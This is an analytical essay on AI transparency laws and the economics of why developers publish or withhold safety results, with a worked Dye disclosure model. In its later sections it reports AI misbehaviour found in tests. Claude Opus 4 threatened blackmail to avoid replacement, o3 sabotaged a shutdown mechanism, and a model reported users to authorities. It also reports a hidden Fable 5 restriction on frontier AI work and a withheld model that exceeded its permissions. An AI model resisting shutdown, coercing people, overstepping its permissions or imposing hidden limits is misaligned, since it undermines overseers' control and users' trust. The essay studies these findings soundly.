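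Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

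### Labels on synthetic media

The AI Act has separate rules on labelling synthetic media. A company that provides a system for generating pictures, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the result is artificial. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks.

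A label helps people who come across a fake picture, but it doesn't show how often a generator makes forbidden ones. A developer could label every picture and still publish no tests of its safeguards. If someone alters a woman's photograph to undress her, she suffers much the same harm even if the result carries a watermark.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the revised version as close to California's law in many respects. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) explains that developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on risk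 management and report safety incidents.

The main difference for disclosure may be that New York can add to its rules. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps ask for more detail than California does without a new law. Summaries of the penalties differ. BillTrack50 (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

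Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish transparency reports before they deploy new or substantially modified frontier models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains.

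Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

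An auditor could find out whether a developer ran the tests it describes, which nobody can tell from a system card. But the safety frameworks that Illinois requires concern catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition of that term as California's does, with harm to more than 50 people. An auditor who checks a developer against its framework would therefore have little reason to ask about photographs of houses.

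### Two products under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer releases two products in 2027. One is a reasoning model that exceeds every compute threshold and can work out where a photograph was taken as well as o3 could. The other is an image generator that can alter pictures of real people. It took 10^24 operations to train, which is below both the Californian and European thresholds.

| Rules | Reasoning model that locates photographs | Separate image generator |
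|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Public report on capabilities and limits, if the model is beyond the frontier; no penalty | The same |
| Seoul commitments | Similar promise, with a focus on severe risks | Probably none, since they cover general-purpose frontier AI |
| California | Public report, with summaries of catastrophic-risk tests | None |
| New York and Illinois | Similar public reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Probably none |
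| EU model documentation | Input types and other facts, for downstream companies and the authorities | The same, if it counts as a general-purpose model |
| EU Model Report | Full report to the AI Office, perhaps a public summary | Normally none |
| EU labelling | A machine-readable mark on the text | A machine-readable mark on each picture |

The developer of the reasoning model could publish everything the three states require without mentioning geolocation. It could list text as the output, research and writing as the intended uses, and low scores for biological weapons and cyberattacks. In Europe, the AI Office might learn about geolocation from the description of the model's capabilities, and a downstream company might learn about it by asking, but the code gives the person in the photograph no right to see either disclosure.

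The image generator's developer would have to publish even less. It could also argue that a model that makes only pictures lacks the "generality of output" in California's definition of a foundation model. Europe may still treat the model as general-purpose. Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, both known for image generators, signed the EU code, which suggests that they expected the general-purpose rules to matter to them. Even if those rules applied, the developer would not have to publish how often the product undresses people in photographs.

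A developer that builds an image generator by further training a frontier model may have to publish a report under California law, because the state counts the original model's training too and the total could exceed 10^26 operations. Users can't tell from the pictures whether a generator was built this way, and companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. If a developer publishes no report, the public may therefore be unable to tell whether it broke the law or never had to publish one.

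The EU's incident rules could still apply if the image generator were part of a model with systemic risk. Mass-producing sexualized images of real people might count as a breach of fundamental rights. The developer would then have 15 days to report it, though the report would not go to the people in the images.

### Should the duty cover everyday harms?

California's reasons for passing SB 53 support a wider reporting duty. Lawmakers found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Reporting on lesser harms has the same problem, as the gap in the o3 card shows.

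Small harms also add up. If a product had 100 million users and helped one in a million of them injure somebody, 100 people would be hurt. That is twice the number in California's definition, but spread over 100 separate incidents. The victims might never have used the product, and a confidential report to a regulator would not help them protect themselves.

The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly by Representative Daniel Didech, would go further by requiring frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for child protection as well as public safety. Including chatbot providers matters because a chatbot can harm children even if it doesn't run on a frontier model.

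The main objection is that "everyday harm" has no clear boundary. Almost any useful ability can hurt someone, and a developer that had to report every such ability would produce an unusable document. Hochul complained that the original RAISE bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and a general duty to report ordinary harms would be even vaguer.

Regulators also have limited time. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the most advanced models. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If the same officials had to read about photo editing and voice filters, they could easily miss a problem in a report on biological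 weapons.

Lawmakers who insist on covering every harm also risk ending up with no law at all. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called its successor "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch". Opponents can also argue that other laws already deal with many everyday harms, as the investigations of Grok show. But those investigations began after people had been hurt, and a published test could have warned them beforehand.

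These objections are strong against an open-ended duty but much weaker against a short list. Lawmakers could name a few abilities, such as locating photographs, identifying faces, copying voices and altering pictures of real people, and require a capability score and an outcome score for each. Officials could check these few scores quickly, and developers would know exactly what to test.

The duty would need a trigger other than computing power, because a small image generator can do as much damage to one person as a large one. The number of users would be a better measure, since it reflects how many people a product could affect and would spare small companies with few customers. The EU code already includes the number of users among the sources of systemic risk.

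By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so any move to include everyday harms would have to come from the legislature. Lawmakers could make a much smaller change at almost no cost by adding input modalities to the transparency report, so that the public at least knows which models can process photographs.

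## Why developers publish or withhold

When no law requires a developer to report a capability such as photo geolocation, the developer decides based on what it expects to gain or lose by publishing. Economists have long studied the same decision in firms that know more about their products than buyers do. Their simplest model predicts that almost every firm would disclose.

### Why silence should be self-defeating

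Suppose several firms have tested their products, and each knows only its own result. A firm can publish its result or say nothing, but it can't lie, and readers know every firm ran the test. If all the firms stayed silent, readers would assume each had an average result, so any firm that had done better than average would gain by publishing. Once those firms had published, readers would know the silent ones were below average. The best of the remaining firms would then gain by publishing too, and this would continue until every firm except the one with the worst result had published.

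Economists call this process unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that it happens only if disclosure costs nothing and readers know that the firm has the information. If both conditions held, readers would assume that a missing geolocation score was the worst possible, and OpenAI would have published o3's score to correct them.

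### When readers can't tell who ran the test

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the second condition. In his model some firms have no result to publish, and a firm with a bad result can pass itself off as one of them.

Let results be spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let a share *q* of firms have run the test. Suppose these firms withhold any result below *x*. Firms that never ran the test make up a share 1 − *q* of all firms, and their results would have averaged 1/2. Firms hiding a bad result make up a share *qx*, and their results average *x*/2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they judge every silent firm by the combined average:

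((1 − *q*)/2 + *qx*²/2) ÷ ((1 − *q*) + *qx*).

A firm whose result is exactly *x* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *x*. Multiplying out gives

*qx*²/2 + (1 − *q*)*x* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.

This table gives the solution for several values of *q*:

| Firms that ran the test (*q*) | Results they withhold | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
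| 10% | Worst 49% | 5% |
| 50% | Worst 41% | 29% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 90% |

Firms can withhold bad results when readers can't tell whether a silent firm ran the test. Even if nine firms in ten have run it, those whose results fall in the worst quarter can stay silent. This also hurts honest firms that never ran the test, because readers give every silent firm a score of 0.24, while these firms would have scored 0.5 on average.

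Requiring firms to list the tests they have run would remove doubt about whether a firm had run a test, even if it could keep its scores private. Readers would assume a score of 0.5 for a firm that had not run the test. If a firm listed a test but withheld the score, readers would know it was hiding something, and unraveling would start again. For o3, readers would have learned a good deal from a line stating whether OpenAI had tested geolocation.

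The duty makes testing less attractive. At *q* = 0.5, a firm that can hide a bad result expects readers to judge it at about 0.59 if it runs the test and 0.41 if it doesn't. With compulsory lists, it expects 0.5 either way, so a firm that cared only about its reputation would skip the test to save money. Developers have other reasons to test their models, but a list would work better if some tests were compulsory.

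### How AI developers differ from the firms in the model

The model depends on the assumption that everyone agrees which results are bad. People mostly agree about refusal tests, but a high geolocation score is good for a company that wants to sort holiday photographs and bad for someone hiding from a stalker. The worst result is a low score for the company and a high score for the person hiding, so withholding the score can't lead both to infer the worst.

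Readers must also notice the omission and care about it. Before o3's release, only someone who remembered the GPT-4V card had much reason to look for a geolocation test. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the people who follow such documents closely "a minority in the world" (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*). People whose photographs strangers upload may not be customers, so their bad opinion does the developer little harm.

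In Dye's model, whether a firm has a result does not depend on how good the result is. But a developer can skip a test because it expects an embarrassing score, and readers would then be wrong to treat the untested model as average.

Developers also run many tests, and a reader who sees ten good scores may not know whether the developer ran ten tests or 50. Dye's model has a single result, but *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model in which a firm has several pieces of evidence and may publish any selection of them.

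Finally, the model rules out false or misleading results. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released product, but they can't check results for an unreleased, helpful-only version. A developer can also choose easy prompts and publish an accurate but flattering score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) proposes simulating how developers would choose between real disclosure and publishing results chosen to look good if a regulator made more of their internal results public. The paper outlines the simulation but doesn't run it, so it provides no evidence on how developers would behave.

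### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model.

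In the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and would publish reports on dangerous capabilities separately. This schedule is coherent, but it relies on treating a preview differently from a finished product, even though people can misuse either one just as easily.

Critics blamed competition. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that companies that couldn't keep their own transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. The newsletter Transformer noted that Google's launch announcement didn't mention safety. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that an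 AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" when it appeared.

Competitive pressure explains a late system card better than a missing one. If Google had finished its tests, it only had to write them up, and delaying the release by three weeks would have given competitors time. But Google has also held back a product. In May 2025, it wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode.

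OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025 without a system card. "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," a spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reason had some support, since the White House promise also covered only models beyond the frontier. But GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and whether a model leads the industry is a poor guide to whether it can hurt someone.

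xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results, as Fortune's *xAI’s newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report* recounts. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied, "One wonders what evals they ran".

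This comes close to a natural experiment on the listing rule. The theory predicts that once Hendrycks had said xAI had results, readers would assume the worst and xAI would publish them. xAI didn't do so immediately, perhaps because the pressure was too weak or because his description was too vague for readers to know which scores were missing. By December, xAI had published enough about Grok 4.1 to score well on the AI Transparency Atlas, though nobody outside the company can say whether the criticism was the reason.

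OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. According to the online post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. The post adds that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro.

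The post says that "to our best knowledge" OpenAI ran no safety tests on Pro, and outsiders can hardly be more certain than that. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results, or it may have decided that the results for Thinking were enough. Relying on Thinking's results would be risky if Pro gets further on the same problem, since a weaker version's results give only a lower bound on what the stronger version can do.

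Chinese developers publish safety results much less often. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

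These counts give a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and SemiAnalysis offered no comparable figure for American companies. Still, the counts fit the pattern in the table above. When readers think few firms test, they judge a silent firm to be almost average, so the firm loses very little by staying silent.

Competition can't fully explain why developers withhold system cards or publish them late. Anthropic competes in the same market as Google and OpenAI, yet it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. A developer can publish on time if it treats the card as part of the release.

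### Lawsuits, misuse and trade secrets

Costs can keep firms silent even when readers know that all of them ran the test. In the example above, suppose that publishing costs a firm *c*. If firms with results below *x* stay silent, readers estimate their results at *x*/2. A firm with result *x* does equally well by publishing or staying silent when *x* − *c* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, firms with the worst 20% of results would therefore stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) brings several such models together by treating every reason for silence as a cost (or benefit) that only the firm knows. Readers then can't tell whether a firm is silent because its result was bad or because its lawyers are cautious.

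Lawyers have some reason to be cautious about disclosure. In February 2026, a watchdog group used OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to allege that the company had broken California's AI law, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had written in the card that a high cyber risk required extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company replied that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It had also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

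Being quoted by the group is more likely to make developers word their system cards more carefully than to make them stop publishing. If OpenAI had explained less, the group would have had less to quote. But California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so not publishing a card would have created a separate legal problem.

No such duty covers geolocation. If a stalker used o3 to find a victim, the victim's lawyer could cite a published score as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger. But an internal test result disclosed in court would be equally good proof. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives developers a stronger reason to skip the test than to withhold the result, so it harms safety more than ordinary secrecy does.

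*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarizes a workshop discussion in which participants suggested safe harbours, which would protect companies from some liability when they report risks. Participants also supported sharing general findings widely but sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They compared the problem with disclosing software vulnerabilities, where a warning helps people prepare but too much detail helps attackers.

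That comparison justifies withholding a working jailbreak or the steps of a biological attack, but it gives little reason to withhold the share of photographs whose location a model can identify. A stalker who reads o3's score learns that the tool is worth trying, which social media had already shown. The score provides no new method, and it helps the public judge how careful to be when posting photographs.

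Trade secrets explain a different gap, the lack of detail about architecture and training data. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a blog post, argues that competition has changed these documents from full descriptions of a model into reports mostly about safety testing, with the architecture left out. Willison, in *System Card*, found the same card's description of the training data as vague as he had expected. A rival could learn something useful from a list of data sources but almost nothing about how to build a geolocator from an accuracy score, although a good score might encourage it to try.

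### What developers hope to gain

Before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that sharing safety standards put "pressure on all the labs" and helped create a "race to the top". This would work if customers or officials preferred developers that disclosed more, because rivals that disclosed less would then lose business or influence.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). But it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, so it depends on releasing models quickly even as it hopes the market will reward caution.

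Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that candour can also carry political risks. The company warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic has an interest in warning investors about anything that might go wrong, so the warning shows only that the company considered these outcomes possible.

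Withholding information can also damage trust. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the late Gemini card, in a letter published by the activist group PauseAI, according to Fortune (2025). Google had published the card more than four months earlier, which suggests that lateness can hurt a company's reputation even after it publishes. The commitments carried no penalty, however, so Google mainly risked its reputation.

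In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had decided not to release, "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks and permissions it had been given, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Announcing such a decision can make a company look responsible, but the Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may have been explaining a decision that was already becoming public.

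Outsiders can also expose what a developer leaves out, which weakens the case for withholding results. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a web page for ongoing safety results. Within days, according to Goldman, the firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow itself to be shut down. A developer that publishes first can at least explain how it ran the test.

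### Does the press punish candour?

Coverage of GPT-4o's voice imitation was alarmed but not uniformly hostile. Futurism called the incident "terrifying" but included OpenAI's explanation that the cases were rare. Willison told Ars Technica that OpenAI had "a really robust brute force protection" against unapproved voices. He could say this because OpenAI had described the safeguard along with the fault.

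The reaction to Claude Opus 4 was much stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment. In one test, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read in emails that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. It often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

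Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* gave the blackmail rate as 84% in its headline. The figure comes from a scenario that Anthropic built to leave the model two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, so it doesn't show how often Claude would threaten anyone in ordinary use. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also put the behaviour in its headline, although the article reported that the emails were fictional.

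People on social media attacked Anthropic over another test in which the model had reported its users to the authorities, and some said the results made them distrust the company. Goldman worried that such reactions would lead rivals to disclose less. Other coverage was more favorable. Fortune (2025) called the blackmail test "highly contrived" and noted that Anthropic, unlike some competitors, had launched its models with a full safety report.

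By July 2025 Anthropic had also published experiments in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and others frequently resorted to blackmail when they had few options. The original headlines had made Claude look unusually dangerous mainly because Anthropic had published first. A candid developer can correct that impression by running the same tests on competitors' models, though it has an interest in the result.

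In June 2026 Anthropic faced a third outcry, over a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the model would limit its help with developing frontier language models, and that these limits would "not be visible to the user". Researchers accused the company of secretly weakening a product they paid for. Within days Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*.

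The researchers objected to what Anthropic was doing, which they had learned about partly from the card. But even a developer that cared only about avoiding criticism would have had a reason to include the sentence, because users had already begun to notice the restrictions and would probably have been angrier if they had discovered a hidden limit themselves.

### Did developers disclose less afterwards?

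OpenAI published less about voice after GPT-4o. The GPT-Live card omits scores for imitation and speaker identification. The press reaction is one possible cause, but the two documents are nearly two years apart, and OpenAI may have considered the problems solved by then.

Anthropic's record after the blackmail story is better. It added a changelog to the card, and in September 2025 it corrected some wrong figures in a coding evaluation, noting that it had already published the correct figures in an addendum for the next model. It also kept publishing long system cards with uncomfortable findings, including the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

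Still, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Simula also accuses the company of understating how much some safety results had worsened, and finds similar declines in disclosure in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Fear of headlines is unlikely to explain the missing details, because training data attracts far less press attention than blackmail.

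Anthropic also described blackmail differently to different audiences. Its 2026 filing warned that advanced future models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail" but said it was not alleging that Claude currently behaved this way, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Someone who read only the filing might not realize that a Claude model had already done so in a test. The filing is consistent with that result, because the test was artificial and Anthropic has since replaced the model. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

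The filing still contained an unusual number of warnings. Risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the prospectus that Wang and Soni describe, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Companies must disclose risks to investors before selling them shares, and they can face legal penalties if they don't. This requirement led to long descriptions of what might happen, but a general warning about manipulation doesn't show how often a model manipulates people.

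There is little evidence that the backlash made rivals more secretive. Google had published a card late and OpenAI had failed to publish one before Claude Opus 4 came out, and xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without safety reports. The average Transparency Index score fell in 2025, but the index covers so many subjects that a week of bad press can't explain the drop. By October 2026, Google had published a 217-page report, after a critic had called one of its earlier cards meager. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, but new legal duties are at least as likely a cause.

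### Letting outsiders confirm what exists

A developer can always say that it doesn't know about an ability, and sometimes this is true. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warned investors that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Someone with access to the company's test records could tell whether it was unaware of an ability or concealing it.

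*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much outside evaluators working within a developer should publish. If they keep everything confidential, developers may be more willing to let them in, but the public can't press for fixes. Evaluators could instead announce only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, or they could publish a standard rating or a full report. The developer could have a limited time to correct factual errors in a full report and ask for sensitive material to be removed, while the evaluators kept control of the text.

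Dye's model suggests that announcing an evaluation without its findings could push the developer to publish them, provided it is free to do so, although the paper warns that the announcement itself tells outsiders nothing about what the evaluators found. If evaluators announced that they had tested whether a model could locate private homes, the developer could no longer pass as a company that had never checked. It would have to publish the score or let readers draw their own conclusions. The announcement would need to name the test, because "a review of privacy risks" could mean almost anything.
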